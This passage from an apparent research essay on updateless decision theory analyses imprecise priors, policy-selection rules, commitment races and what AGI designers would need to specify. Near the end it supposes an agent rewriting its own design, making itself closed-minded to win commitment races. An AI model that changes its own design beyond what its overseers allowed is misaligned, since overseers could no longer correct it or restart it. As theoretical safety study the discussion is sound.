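| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the AI finds is valued | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

The middle column shows cousin_it's case, in which the AI learns what its makers value and acts on it. In the last column, each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the world where the other hypothesis is true. The AI then ignores what it learns and makes rainbows everywhere, because they are easier to make. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. He argues that a broad prior will contain some of them, and that the same problem arises when an agent tries to learn which prior is correct.

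Imprecise priors lead to a similar result without any unusual values. Suppose Alice has two candidate priors, p = 0.05 and p = 0.30, and will reflect on which she endorses before she acts. By both priors, her reflection is equally likely to favour either one, whatever the predictor's type, and the normal predictor foresees the result. Acting on that result is worth −0.75 by the first prior and −2 by the second. Always daring is worth −0.5 and −3, and backing down is worth −1 by both. Daring is therefore best by the first prior and backing down is best by the second, while acting on her reflection is best by neither. Maximality permits her to act on her reflection but doesn't require it, so if Alice is to use what she concludes about her priors, her design must make her replace them.

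Demski writes as though there is a correct prior to find. He compares this to a kind of moral realism in which the standard is our own but we can still be wrong about it. If he is right, a credal set may be temporary, and the agent should keep reflecting. But reflection might end with several priors that the agent endorses equally, in which case it would still need a way to select a policy.

Wei Dai questioned whether updatelessness was to blame. An agent that updates might also start out fairly sure that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Good priors would give such gods little weight, and Dai regards working out what our priors should be as a task for philosophy rather than a problem about learning. Demski answered that the updateless agent is worse off, as in Lizard World, because evidence and feedback can't reduce the weight its prior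 gives the god. An imprecise updateless agent has a further difficulty, because avoiding apples is permissible if even one distribution in its set gives the god substantial weight.

Martín Soto, who has also worked on updatelessness, thinks the conflict has no general solution. An agent that never revises is stuck with its prior, but revising may harm it, for example by exposing it to information that others can use against it. The agent has no way to tell in advance, in every case, which revisions are safe. Soto sees no reason why revisions about which beliefs the agent endorses would be different, since someone could punish those too.

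Demski hopes for a compromise. If Omega keeps returning with the same coin toss, for example, the agent could pay some of the time, gaining part of the benefit of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in one branch. Soto replies that this only means choosing one side of the dilemma some of the time and the other side the rest of the time. He would rather study the priors humans actually have and the environment they live in, for instance by asking which ways of getting information from people are safe. Demski still sees value in general theory that rests on simplifying assumptions, as long as later work makes them more realistic.

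Alice's game gives Soto limited support. Being willing to revise saves her from a crash if the predictor is crazy but lowers her payoff by 1 if it is normal, and she can't tell which kind she faces from any formal feature of the revision. Whether being willing to revise is worth it depends on p, which depends on the predictors in her particular world.

### What does a predictor predict?

The normal predictor is supposed to foresee Alice's policy perfectly. If her interval for p straddles 0.10, her credal set, utilities and decision rule don't determine a policy, so a predictor that knows only these can't tell what she will do. It also has to know how she picks between the two permissible policies. If she takes the first permissible policy on a list, the predictor needs the list. If she uses a random device, the predictor has to foresee the device's result, or it can only give the probability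 of each policy. Her choice can be perfectly predictable even if she has no reason for it.

Suppose the predictor doesn't know how Alice picks and can't put odds on it. It is then in much the same position as she is. If it dares, its expected payoff could be anything from 0 to −10, depending on how likely she is to dare, while swerving gets it −1. Both options are permissible for it too. A predictor that applies Γ-maximin will swerve, so Alice can gain by being hard to predict when the other party is cautious. An optimistic predictor will dare, and the outcome then depends on a pick she hasn't made. When both parties have several permissible policies, neither can settle its own choice by predicting the other's, because the other may not have chosen yet.

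When the selection rule is known, this uncertainty disappears, and others then respond to the rule. A counterpart that wants Alice to back down can use the rule to find out what would make her do so. It may be unable to change the facts about predictors, but it can tell her stories about them, and some may be plausible enough to change her credal set.

| How Alice selects a policy | She backs down once |
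|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | the highest p in her set is above 0.10 |
| Midpoint prior, or minimax regret | the midpoint of her interval is above 0.10 |
| Inertia, having planned to dare | every p in her set is above 0.10 |
| Avoiding exploitation, among permissible policies | every p in her set is above 0.10 |
| Unexploitable design | never |

Γ-maximin protects Alice best against crashes, but it is also the easiest of these rules to exploit by exaggerating the risk of a crash. The counterpart only has to persuade her to take seriously one distribution on which more than one in ten predictors are crazy, and a believable account of how a predictor might dare by mistake could be enough. Under inertia, the counterpart has to persuade her to rule out every distribution on which crazy predictors are rarer than one in ten, which is much harder to do with a story.

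Alice therefore has a motive to be known for a selection rule that makes her hard to persuade, and so does everyone she bargains with. This creates another commitment race, over selection rules instead of policies. If both drivers plan to dare and then adopt inertia, and both have intervals that straddle the threshold, neither can be persuaded to change plans and they crash. For Alice, a counterpart that commits to daring before learning anything about her belongs to the crazy type, which includes anyone who dares regardless of her policy. So p depends partly on how many agents expect to benefit from being hard to persuade, and the designers of such agents have some influence over that number.

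### What designers would have to specify

Macé and colleagues want this research to lead to concrete recommendations for the people who oversee AGI systems, but say it hasn't yet. An instruction to be open-mindedly updateless would leave much unsettled.

Updateless decision theorists disagree about when time 0 is, according to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. One view puts it as early as possible, even before the agent existed, when the agent could have known only what pure reason can establish. The essay's objection is that this magnifies any error in the prior. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it once got some mathematics wrong. With imprecise priors, an early time 0 also makes more of the agent's behaviour depend on the selection rule, because the agent knew less then and its credal set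 is likely to be wider. A later time 0 narrows the set, but gives up the benefits of having been committed earlier.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses two possible ways around the problem. One is to construct a prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent is smart, though nobody has shown how. The other is for the agent to choose its policy using everything it currently knows, instead of going back to an earlier standpoint. That agent might start modifying itself as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing. According to the essay, letting a new agent modify itself is therefore unsafe unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

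Designers would also have to say how the agent forms its revised prior, including how it keeps the observation that prompted the new idea from influencing its estimate of p. If the revised prior can be a set, they need a decision rule, a selection rule for the policies that remain, and a test for when a new idea justifies selecting again. These choices interact. If the agent uses Γ-maximin and has a loose standard for what counts as a serious hypothesis, anyone can sway it by suggesting a frightening one. An agent that uses inertia and has wide credal sets will rarely change its policy, even when given good reasons. Publishing the selection rule lets normal counterparts respond to it, which helps if the rule makes the agent hard to exploit and hurts if it shows them how to manipulate the agent.

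The agent may also change its own design. Macé and colleagues think an agent with the best-policy design would want to make itself closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computation, could lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or changes how others treat it. Their example of the last is that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. Imprecise priors strengthen this motive. A counterpart simulating an open-minded agent with a credal set has to work out which new ideas the agent will have, what set each idea will lead to, and how the agent will choose among the remaining policies, whereas "always dare" is easy to check. An agent in a commitment race could decide to become closed-minded for this reason alone, so designers who want it to remain open-minded would have to prevent that change or remove the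 advantage it brings.

Without a selection rule, the software will still act when two policies remain. A routine written to find the best policy might, for example, return the first one that no other policy beats. Whether Alice crashes into a crazy predictor would then depend on the order in which someone listed her options.
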